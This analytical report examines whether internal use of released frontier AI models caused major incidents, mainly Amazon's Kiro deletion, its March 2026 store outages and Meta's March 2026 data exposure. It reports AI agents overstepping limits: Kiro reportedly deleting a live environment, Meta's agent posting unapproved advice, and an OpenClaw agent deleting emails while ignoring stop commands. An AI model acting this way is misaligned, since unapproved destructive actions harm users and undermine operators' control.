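# Major incidents from companies' internal use of released frontier AI models, and how to tell AI-caused failures from ordinary ones

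## What would count as a major incident caused by internal AI use

Internal use of AI is an organisation's use of an AI model in its own work, such as writing software, running computers or helping staff, rather than selling it as a product. Large technology companies have made it routine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30 percent of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*. Jacobs reported in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon wants 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Companies, officials and outside experts disagree about whether such use has caused a major security or reliability incident.

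The disagreement intensified in November 2026, when failures within about a week hit Microsoft's email and office services, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Bryan Bedford, spoke of "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, thought coincidence improbable and suspected a shared dependency, such as AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, considered a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Senator Mark Warner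 blamed AI for finding so many flaws that organisations had to repair them all at once, on systems that could not handle changes that fast, an explanation that could hold even if no AI agent broke a server.

People can also agree on most of the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether AI caused it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, let the company's coding tool Kiro change a live system without human intervention. According to Jacobs, who relays what four people familiar with the matter said, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". Much of this dispute is about what "cause" means. GeekWire described the underlying question as who or what is responsible when something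 goes wrong.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. This section concerns language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and produce more of both on request. A released model is one that paying customers can use, rather than one its developer is still testing internally. Writers on AI governance often use "internal use" to mean a developer's use of its own model before release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. This report uses the term more broadly, to include a bank or cloud provider using a released model on its own systems, or an AI developer using a model it already sells.

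A coding agent is software in which a model reads code, runs commands and changes systems with little step-by-step direction, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to a person. An engineer might ask a coding agent to fix a slow web page, and it will look for the relevant files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they fail.

A code change normally passes several checks before it reaches the public. An engineer edits a copy of the program and submits the difference. A colleague reads it (code review), and a machine runs automated tests on it. If both go well, the team releases the change to the live system, called "production". Careful teams release it first to a small group of machines, the "canary", and then to larger and larger groups, pausing at each stage to watch for errors and keeping a way to undo the change. In *AI code quality*, an essay on these checks,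 the programmer Hall (2026) argues that agents strain the process because they produce plausible changes faster than a team can understand them, and because tests that an agent wrote may repeat the agent's own mistaken assumption.

Some changes reach live systems through fewer steps. An engineer with sufficient permissions can run a command directly on a live system, where it takes effect immediately. Updates to settings and data may also skip steps that the company requires for code. An agent with an engineer's permissions can make changes in these ways too.

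Normal safeguards are all of these protections, switched on, plus those that come with the model or its tool. For example, AWS told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise.

### Five conditions

A case answers the question with yes if it meets all of the following:

1. The model was a frontier model, and customers could already buy access to it.
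2. The organisation was using it in its own work.
3. Normal safeguards were in place.
4. The harm was major.
5. AI was a cause, in the sense that the incident would not have happened without it.

Checking which model was involved is hard because companies tend to name a tool rather than a model, if they name anything. Amazon's statement on its retail outages of early 2026 refers only to "an AI tool", so an outsider cannot tell which model was running or whether it was close to the frontier.

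The condition about safeguards is meant to exclude experiments and recklessness. If a team turns off every protection to see what a model will do, the result doesn't show what happens in ordinary use. The condition is still met if a test ran as intended but missed the fault, though not if someone had disabled the test. The December incident at AWS is harder to classify, because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and Amazon made peer review for production access mandatory only afterwards. Too strict a reading would exclude nearly every incident, since almost any serious failure involves a gap in some safeguard. It seems more sensible to ask whether the organisation was working as it usually did, including any usual gaps, and to record the gap as a further cause.

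An incident meets the causal condition if it would not have happened without the factor under examination. Applying this but-for test requires stating what would have replaced that factor. For an AI agent, the fairer comparison is with a competent engineer who has the same task and permissions, rather than with no replacement at all. With no replacement, every harmful change by an agent would pass the test, since nobody would have made that change at that moment. Whether the engineer would have done the same damage can usually be answered only with a probability.

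Under the but-for test, user error and AI can both be causes of the same incident. In the Kiro case, AI was a cause if an engineer given the same task would have repaired the system without deleting its environment. The excess permissions were also a cause if narrower ones would have stopped the deletion. Amazon defended Kiro by writing that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is no doubt true, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the test depends on what would have happened that day without it.

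### Four roles for AI

AI can enter the chain of causes in four ways. The examples are invented.

- As actor, AI makes the harmful change itself: a coding agent at a retailer, told to free some disk space, deletes the folder that holds the day's orders.
- As adviser, it tells a person what to do: an engineer at a bank asks a chatbot how to restart a payment server, types in the command it suggests, and payments stop.
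- As author, it writes code that later fails: a model writes the date routine for an airline's booking system, a colleague approves it, and check-in breaks on 29 February.
- As finder, it discovers a flaw whose repair does the damage: a hospital's security team uses a model to find a weakness in its records system, installs the fix that night, and the system does not start again in the morning.

Much public argument comes from not distinguishing the roles AI can play in an incident, such as writing the code or advising an engineer. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents that is labelled as AI-generated, attributes outages in Amazon's store and at AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon maintains that AI-written code played no part, that AWS was not involved, and that in one retail incident an engineer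 followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Someone who hears only that "no AI-written code" was involved could easily conclude that AI had no role at all.

When AI's role is to find a flaw, the organisation using it is often not the one that suffers the outage. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) that a security startup called Calif used AI to help uncover a bug in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. Java's owner, Oracle, then released an update. Suppose a bank installs such an update and its systems go down. AI may pass the but-for test, but the bank was not using AI, so the case fails the condition about internal use. Warner's explanation of the November outages could therefore be entirely right even if none of them counted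 as an incident caused by internal AI use.

### Why one incident has several causes

After a serious failure, an organisation usually writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. Engineers distinguish the root cause, which is the fault the investigation treats as the origin, from contributing factors, which are conditions that made the incident possible or worse. A latent defect is a fault in a running system that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it.

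The root cause of an incident depends partly on where investigators stop asking why, so a company can deny that AI was the cause while its own staff list AI as a factor. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) recounts that an internal Amazon briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, listed the use of generative AI among the "contributing factors" in the company's outages. Amazon replied that only one outage had anything to do with AI, and stated publicly that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. The note and Amazon's response can both be true of that outage if "cause" means root cause, but they conflict about the others.

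The July 2024 failure at CrowdStrike, a security company, shows that a single crash can have many causes. Its Falcon program runs in the innermost layer of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine, and frequently receives files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that the company shipped that February. A new type of file was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard in position 21, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read that input. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value in that position. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

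The crashes came from what CrowdStrike called a "confluence" of issues, none of which was enough on its own. The program lacked a check that would have stopped it from reading too far. The tool that validated new files was written on the assumption that all 21 inputs would arrive. The tests passed because they used the same wildcard as the early files. CrowdStrike also did not release the file in stages, though a staged release might have confined the crashes to a small group of machines. Several of these faults would each pass the but-for test.

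### How large is "major"

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was just over 97 percent of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July. That number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so it was roughly back to normal after ten days.

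The other point of comparison is an outage in October 2025, when AWS lost access to DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend, in its Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one automated program draws up lists of working servers, and three independent copies of another, called enactors, enter the newest list in the directory. On the night of 19 October, one enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second enactor had installed a newer list, which the slow enactor overwrote with its old one. The second enactor then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which left the entry empty. The automation could not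 repair the entry, so engineers had to fix it manually.

AWS named the root cause as a latent race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process acts first. Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half, from 11:48 pm to 2:20 pm Pacific time the next day. In the meantime, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had built up such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established recovery procedure for that situation.

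The failure affected most services in AWS's most popular region, InfoQ (2025) reported. Heise's *AWS Outage* lists Amazon's video and music streaming among the affected services, along with the messenger Signal, which was down for hours. *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the monitoring company APIContext, counts 141 AWS services and more than 3,500 companies in 60 countries as affected.

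A case need not be this big to count as major. AWS sets a lower bar for its public summaries. It promises one when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and disables a significant percentage of a service, or when it results from a total power failure or a significant network failure. AWS doesn't define "significant" with numbers, and statutes on reportable incidents set their own thresholds. A workable threshold for an outage is that it lasts for hours and stops work at many organisations outside the one that made the mistake. A security incident is better judged by how many people's data was exposed or destroyed, how sensitive the data was, and whether anyone can undo the damage than by how long it lasted.

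Duration alone would be a misleading measure for outages too. Jacobs says the Kiro interruption lasted 13 hours, nearly as long as the October failure. But its reach was far smaller, since Amazon says it affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions and brought no customer inquiries.

Neither CrowdStrike nor AWS named a language model among its causes. CrowdStrike explicitly distinguished the faulty file from the AI features in its product, and Hall makes the same point about AWS, whose published cause was a defect in automation. This doesn't prove that no model was involved, because a company can describe a fault without saying who or what wrote the code. But the TechRadar piece presents the October outage as a preview of what AI-written code will bring, and nothing in AWS's explanation supports that connection. Ordinary automation took down millions of machines in the CrowdStrike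 outage and thousands of companies' services in the AWS one, and both faults got past checks meant to catch them. An outage's size is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it, and so is its spreading faster than people could react.

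## Amazon's outages of December 2025 and March 2026

Amazon sells customers the same AI coding tools it uses on its own systems, so it had a commercial interest in whether AI was blamed for two sets of failures. In December 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live AWS system. In March 2026, Amazon's online store failed several times within a week, and an internal note linked a longer run of failures to changes made with generative AI. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved in the December incident and in one of the March failures, but denies that AI caused either.

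### The deletion at AWS

The Financial Times made the December incident public in February 2026 with *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. It relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and several unnamed employees. According to these sources, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (roughly, the servers, software and settings on which a service runs), and a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon explained what issue Kiro was meant to resolve or why recovery took so long.

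Deleting a cloud environment and rebuilding it is a common repair. Engineers often keep a written description of an environment from which software can build a fresh copy, so this may be the quickest way to fix a broken test system. On a live system, a careful engineer would normally build the replacement first, move customers to it and only then delete the old one. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro used the common repair on a live system and cut customers off.

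Amazon replied in a blog post and in statements to several outlets. The table separates what the newspaper's sources reported from what Amazon has said.

| Point | Unnamed sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI tools were involved, by coincidence |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Reach | A system that customers use to explore their costs | Cost Explorer only, in one region in mainland China |
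| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one, though they normally would | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |

The two accounts conflict less than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. GeekWire observed that the Financial Times' report had already included the "user error" defence and that Amazon's post mostly restated it. The post doesn't mention the deletion, so it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose it. Amazon flatly denied other parts of the report and would probably have denied this part too if it were false. The omission is only mild evidence, but it supports the four sources' account.

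Amazon's post doesn't say how many hours the interruption lasted, and an AWS spokesperson called it a "brief event" in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon also objected to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, although the Financial Times reported that the company's internal postmortem used it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released that postmortem. It would probably settle most of the open factual questions.

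### Which model Kiro was running

Kiro is built around models that other companies may have developed, and its users choose among them from a menu. Kiro's *Claude Opus 4.5 support for AWS IAM Identity Center users* (2025), an update notice dated 12 December 2025, days from the incident, shows the menu. It offered four models from the AI developer Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5). Kiro charged 2.2 times its basic credit rate for Opus, 1.3 times for either version of Sonnet and 0.4 times for Haiku.

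Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times named the model that made the change. Customers could buy access to all four, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were among the most capable models on sale that month. If Amazon's engineers chose from the same models as its customers, Kiro was quite likely running a frontier model, but they could have picked a cheaper or older one. They may also have had an internal version of the tool with other options. The December case therefore probably involved a released frontier model, but the public record doesn't establish this.

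### The earlier incident with Amazon Q Developer

Employees told the Financial Times that the Kiro incident was the second in recent months to centre on one of Amazon's AI tools. Three of them said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that Amazon's engineers used to write code before Kiro. A senior AWS employee said that in both incidents engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is accurate, Q was the actor in the earlier incident, although a chatbot for programmers would more often be an adviser or an author.

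Amazon accepts that the second incident happened but says it happened outside AWS. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", thereby acknowledging two incidents, and said that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon.

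Very little else is known about the Q incident. The Financial Times did not report what Q did, which system failed or how long the failure lasted. Some retellings were more definite than the original. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* dated both incidents to December, but the Financial Times dated only the Kiro incident to that month. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* stated as fact that Amazon's own AI tools had caused two AWS outages. Both articles drew on the Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate it. The Q incident is evidence that the December case was not the only one of its kind at Amazon, but it is too thinly documented to show much more.

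### Testing "user error, not AI error"

Amazon makes three claims in its defence: that the engineer's permissions were wrong, that any tool or manual action could have caused the same issue, and that the presence of AI was a coincidence. The first two could both be true even if AI was a cause, so only the third, if true, would rule out Kiro as a cause.

Amazon says that the engineer's AWS role, the set of permissions the engineer was working under, allowed more than it should have. According to the employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, so Kiro could delete whatever the engineer could. The excess permissions were therefore probably a cause, but a person or program still had to choose to use them.

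AWS told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two are hard to separate, because broad permissions and an agent's autonomy can cause a failure together. Experienced staff often have more permissions than they need, and their employer relies on their judgement to avoid misuse. An agent with the same permissions may have different judgement, and it can act before a person notices. Permissions that were tolerable for an engineer might therefore become dangerous once the engineer hands them to an agent.

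AI can still be a cause of a failure even if any tool could have produced it. The relevant comparison is how often agents and competent engineers make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents delete the live environment in 5 of every 100 such jobs and engineers in 1 of 100. Engineers would then have made the same mistake in at most one of the agents' five deletions, so the chance that using an agent made the difference would be at least 80 percent.

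The but-for test applies most directly to Amazon's claim of coincidence. Kiro's involvement would have been a coincidence if an engineer had deleted the environment by hand while Kiro was running a harmless check in another window. It would also have been one, in a looser sense, if the engineer had already decided on the deletion and only used Kiro to type the commands. But according to the newspaper's sources, the agent itself chose the deletion. Amazon would need to show that the engineer would have chosen it anyway, and it gives no evidence of this in its post.

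Amazon also said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, an agent could still have caused this incident, because agents and engineers could fail equally often but on different jobs. On the public evidence, "user error" fairly describes part of what happened, and AI was probably also a cause. The main uncertainty is whether the sources described Kiro's choice correctly.

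### Whether normal safeguards were in place

Three safeguards could have stopped the deletion: the limits of the engineer's role, Kiro's requests for approval, and a second person's approval of the change. Amazon has acknowledged that the role was too broad. Kiro's requests for approval are harder to assess because Amazon says Kiro asks before taking any action by default, which doesn't fully match the tool's documentation.

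The 2026 version of Kiro's documentation page *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands "without asking for approval at each step". However, according to Kiro's security documentation, commands that the tool does not recognise and changes to protected files need the user's approval in every mode, though users can put commands on a trusted list, which has its own approval policy. The settings may have been different in December 2025. If they were similar, a command to delete a live environment would have required approval unless someone had already marked it as trusted.

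Either the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro proposed it, or an earlier setting let Kiro proceed without asking. Amazon's phrase "user error" fits the first case better, because a person had a chance to stop the deletion and didn't. In the second case, nobody reviewed the deletion before Kiro carried it out. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the AI work "without intervention" fits the second case better, but it is too general to decide between them.

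The clearest gap is the lack of approval by a second person. The Financial Times reported that such approval was normally required, but that the engineers in both incidents did not need it. AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it had been customary but not enforced everywhere. The Stack noted that Amazon did not define who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

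Still, nobody has reported that the engineers switched off a protection to experiment. They seem to have been working with permissions and exceptions that AWS ordinarily allowed, so the December incident counts as normal use with a gap in the safeguards. The classification hardly affects the final answer, because the incident was too small to be major, and the newspaper's sources described no damage beyond Cost Explorer.

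### The store outages of March 2026

The March incidents did much more harm. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which relied partly on Financial Times reporting. In the worst, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see their account information or view prices for six hours.

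Press reports said Amazon lost about 6.3 million orders on 5 March. For an incident on Monday 2 March, they reported about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million errors. The lost-order figures are presumably estimates, made by comparing actual orders with the number expected at that time. Some customers will have come back later, so the lasting loss was probably smaller. Still, the reported loss on 5 March was about fifty times larger than on 2 March, so it is important to know which incident involved AI.

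Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous code deployment. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, linked one of the recent outages to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the incidents were "separate, unrelated operational issues".

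Amazon's post doesn't give the date of the incident that involved AI. It is more likely to be the 2 March incident, because Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to a faulty deployment and didn't link it to AI advice. This is an inference, since an engineer who follows bad advice can also deploy faulty code, and there were two other high-severity incidents that week.

The size of the 5 March outage would make it major under most definitions. It lasted for hours and interrupted sales for the many independent businesses that sell through Amazon's store. If bad advice from an AI tool led to this outage, it would be one of the strongest candidates for a major incident caused by internal AI use. If the advice led to the 2 March incident instead, the case is weaker, because the reported losses are far smaller and the duration is unclear. Amazon would do more to settle the matter by giving the date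 of the incident that involved the advice than by making general statements about AI.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's one-sentence description of the incident involving AI was that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Employees write and edit the pages of such a wiki, which often contain instructions for running particular systems. The pages become outdated when a system changes and nobody rewrites them.

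An AI tool that answers questions about a company's systems typically searches internal pages and gives the relevant passages to a model, which writes an answer. If the search returns an old page, the model may treat it as current. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the page did not state the bad advice directly and that the tool drew a conclusion from it. If so, the tool may have made an error in reasoning in addition to the error in the page, or it may have reasoned correctly from information that was once true.

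Amazon wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI", although by its own description the engineer was following the AI tool's advice. It said its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". That reasonably explains why the mistake spread so far, but not why the engineer made it.

For the but-for test, the natural comparison is with an engineer who looks up the same question without AI. That engineer might have found the same wiki page and been misled by it, in which case the outdated page was the cause that mattered and the tool only repeated its error. But someone reading the page directly could check the date of its last edit, notice that it referred to retired systems, or ask the team that runs the service. A short, confidently worded answer from an AI tool can hide those warning signs. An engineer without AI might also have found nothing and asked a colleague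 who knew better.

Amazon has not published the details needed to judge which of these is most likely, such as whether the tool showed its source and what the wiki page looked like. The AI tool's advice was probably a cause of the engineer's mistake, but without those details it is hard to say how much worse the advice was than the wiki alone. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. If that means correcting old pages, it would help engineers who read the wiki themselves as well as those who ask the tool.

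### The note about a "trend of incidents"

The briefing note behind the controversy was written for a weekly meeting of Amazon's retail technology teams on Tuesday 10 March. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technical foundations, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which quoted from an email obtained by the Financial Times. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (how much breaks when one change goes wrong) and cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Roytburg reported that the pattern went back to the third quarter, presumably of 2025.

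Treadwell also acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were not yet fully established, according to Roytburg's summary of CNBC's reporting. Even if Amazon's normal safeguards were in place, they may not have included any designed for the mistakes that AI tools make.

Someone removed the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg credited this finding to the Financial Times and wrote that the newspaper had seen both versions. Fortune (2026) credited it to CNBC in an article on 18 March and said that both news organisations had viewed documents containing the original wording. Amazon did not address the deletion in its post that month.

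The deletion is weak evidence about AI's role because it has two plausible explanations. A colleague may have found that the incidents did not support the claim, or managers may have wanted to keep an embarrassing but accurate statement out of a document that many employees would read. The original wording is better evidence, since people with access to incident records wrote it for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of tools their employer was promoting. But it was still a draft, and the public has seen only a few phrases of it.

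Amazon's reply and the draft could both be right. The draft described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI tools covered the recent outages discussed at the meeting. Amazon also said that the March incidents involved no AI-written code, but the draft used the broader term "AI-assisted", which includes changes a person makes on an AI tool's advice. The earlier incident with Q, which Amazon placed outside AWS, may have been part of the longer trend, though no one has reported that it was.

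The disagreement is sharper over whether AI tools make incidents more common. Amazon had said in February that it had no "compelling evidence" that they do. When the Financial Times reported on the note, Amazon told a journalist that this was still its position, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. The Register added that Amazon had supplied no data that would let anyone check. A trend attributed to AI-assisted changes would be at least some evidence of the kind Amazon said it lacked, unless the draft was mistaken or such changes had become so common that they turned up in most incidents. The last possibility is serious because AI is in daily use across the company.

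Some of the early coverage overstated AI's role. Amazon complained that the Financial Times had suggested AI-written code caused several store outages, and said that other outlets kept repeating this after the newspaper corrected some of its assertions. The available evidence supports only the claims that AI gave bad advice in one incident and that Amazon's own staff described a wider pattern in a draft.

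### The remedies and what they imply

Accounts differ on whether Amazon's response was aimed at AI. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior approval, and wrote in its post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

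Other measures applied more widely. Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most important parts of the store, according to Roytburg, citing CNBC. NDTV described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on these systems must get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them.

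The reset and Amazon's denial are compatible if the two-review rule covers every change to the 335 critical systems, whether or not AI was used. Amazon would then have introduced new approval requirements that affected engineers using AI tools, but none specifically for them. A rule with that scope implies that managers were concerned about any faulty change reaching too many customers too easily, not only AI-assisted ones.

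That concern also applies to the December incident. AWS blamed a misconfigured role but responded with mandatory peer review and staff training. If the role had been the only problem, correcting it would have been enough. After both sets of failures, Amazon required a second person to review an engineer's changes before they reached the live system, which suggests that the lack of such a check contributed to the failures. This is weaker evidence about AI's role, because a second reviewer guards against mistakes by both people and agents.

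A company's remedies are also imperfect evidence of what caused a failure. Companies often add reviews after an embarrassing failure because reviews are familiar and quick to introduce, whether or not they would have prevented it. A second reviewer might well have stopped the deletion of a live environment, but might have missed the bad advice in March if it looked plausible and the only documentation was the outdated wiki.

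Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* analyses the March outages as a governance problem and a lesson about enterprise risk. Both of Amazon's own explanations give this view some support, because they point to weak limits on what one person could change. But AI may still have contributed, because limits that were adequate when engineers worked at their own pace may become inadequate when AI tools let them make more changes, or change systems they know less well.

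Staff cuts are a competing explanation for the run of outages. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, as Roytburg noted. If people who knew particular systems left, their remaining colleagues would have had fewer experts to ask and fewer people to keep the wiki up to date, and might have relied more on AI tools. No published evidence connects the layoffs to a specific outage, but because staffing and AI use changed during the same months, it is harder to attribute the whole reported trend to AI.

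## Meta's internal data exposure of March 2026

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed bad advice from an AI agent and gave colleagues access to sensitive data they weren't authorized to see. Someone at Amazon also acted on bad advice from an AI tool that month. The technology news site The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. Some later articles claim that the agent itself got past Meta's access controls, which would be a much more alarming failure.

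### From a forum question to exposed data

The incident happened about a week before Meta confirmed it on 18 March. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to OODA Loop's summary of a TechCrunch article. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes a chain reaction that left systems with sensitive company and user data open to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, adds that the advice contained "inaccurate information". The question, the advice and the name of the affected system are not public. The agent may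 have invented a step, relied on an old document or correctly answered a slightly different question.

The agent posted its answer without approval, and its advice was wrong. If it had waited for approval, the engineer would have read the answer first and might have spotted the mistake, or might have pasted the answer into the thread unchanged.

Nobody has publicly explained why the agent posted. Several articles compare the incident to one that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described in February. She had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion but to do nothing without her approval. It deleted more than 200 messages and ignored her commands to stop, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session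 to fit its model's limit on text. The same thing could have happened in March, but a single forum question is much less likely than a full inbox to exceed that limit. Perhaps nobody had told the agent to ask before posting.

### What "Sev 1" says about harm

Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a thesis that draws on Facebook's incident records, describes the scale as it was in 2017, when it had three levels and SEV1 was the highest. SEV1 covered events such as the outage of an entire product or data centre, while SEV3 covered contained failures that customers barely noticed. Meta has evidently added a level above Sev 1 since then, so these examples are only a rough guide to the current rating.

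The thesis's examples for each level are all outages or technical impairments, so they don't show how Meta rates a data exposure, or how many records or viewers it takes to reach Sev 1. The level also reflected an incident's worst point, and engineers did not lower it as they brought the problem under control. If Meta still follows that rule, a Sev 1 rating could stand even if it turned out that nobody had opened any files.

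Meta encourages its staff to declare incidents, which it calls SEVs. In a talk at @Scale, a conference series on large computer systems, its engineers suggested that having more SEVs makes the company more reliable. A SEV alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, but a high severity level is more informative. According to the thesis, only about 5 percent of 2017 incidents involving one common type of network switch were rated SEV1. The rating probably means that Meta's staff considered the exposure serious and urgent, but it doesn't measure the damage.

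Meta's spokesperson said "no user data was mishandled". A source also said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or made the data public, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports Meta's statement that nothing leaked outside the company. But Meta has not said how many people's data was exposed or whether it has a complete record of who looked at it. "Mishandled" is also vague, and many users would say a company has mishandled their data if it lets unauthorised staff see it, even if nobody misuses it.

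### The conflicting accounts

In most reports, including those by The Information and the Guardian, the agent gave faulty advice and a person followed it. Other accounts differ on what the agent did. They include SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, Speak's *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident*, a VentureBeat analysis and a ComplexDiscovery article.

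| Account | What the agent did | What exposed the data |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, as other outlets relay it | Posted advice without approval | An employee followed the advice |
| Meta's public statement | Answered a question and did nothing else | An engineer acted on the answer without enough checking |
| SentiSense | Bypassed authorisation checks | The agent's own actions |
| VentureBeat | Used valid credentials and privileged access | The agent's own actions, which passed every identity check |
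| ComplexDiscovery | Posted an answer meant for one engineer | The content of the post |
| Speak | Summarised a confidential document | Passages from unrelated internal sources in the agent's answer |

The last four accounts are hard to reconcile even with one another, because the agent variously bypassed the checks, passed them, or merely copied confidential text into an answer.

The confirmed facts support the version in which a person followed bad advice. Meta's statement alone would not establish this, because the company has an interest in blaming a person. But The Information had seen the internal documents, and outlets relaying its report also say that an employee acted on the advice. SentiSense gives no source for its claim that the agent bypassed the checks, and it dates the exposure to 18 March, the day Meta confirmed it. VentureBeat concedes that no forensic explanation is public.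 The number of articles repeating a version is weak evidence, since most of them trace back to The Information.

The confusion may have started with The Information's opening sentence, which said that a "rogue" agent's unapproved action had led to the exposure. That action was the forum post. A shortened retelling can easily leave out the employee who came between the post and the exposure, which makes the agent seem to have exposed the data itself. Automated databases can add further errors. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but the tool only resembled OpenClaw.

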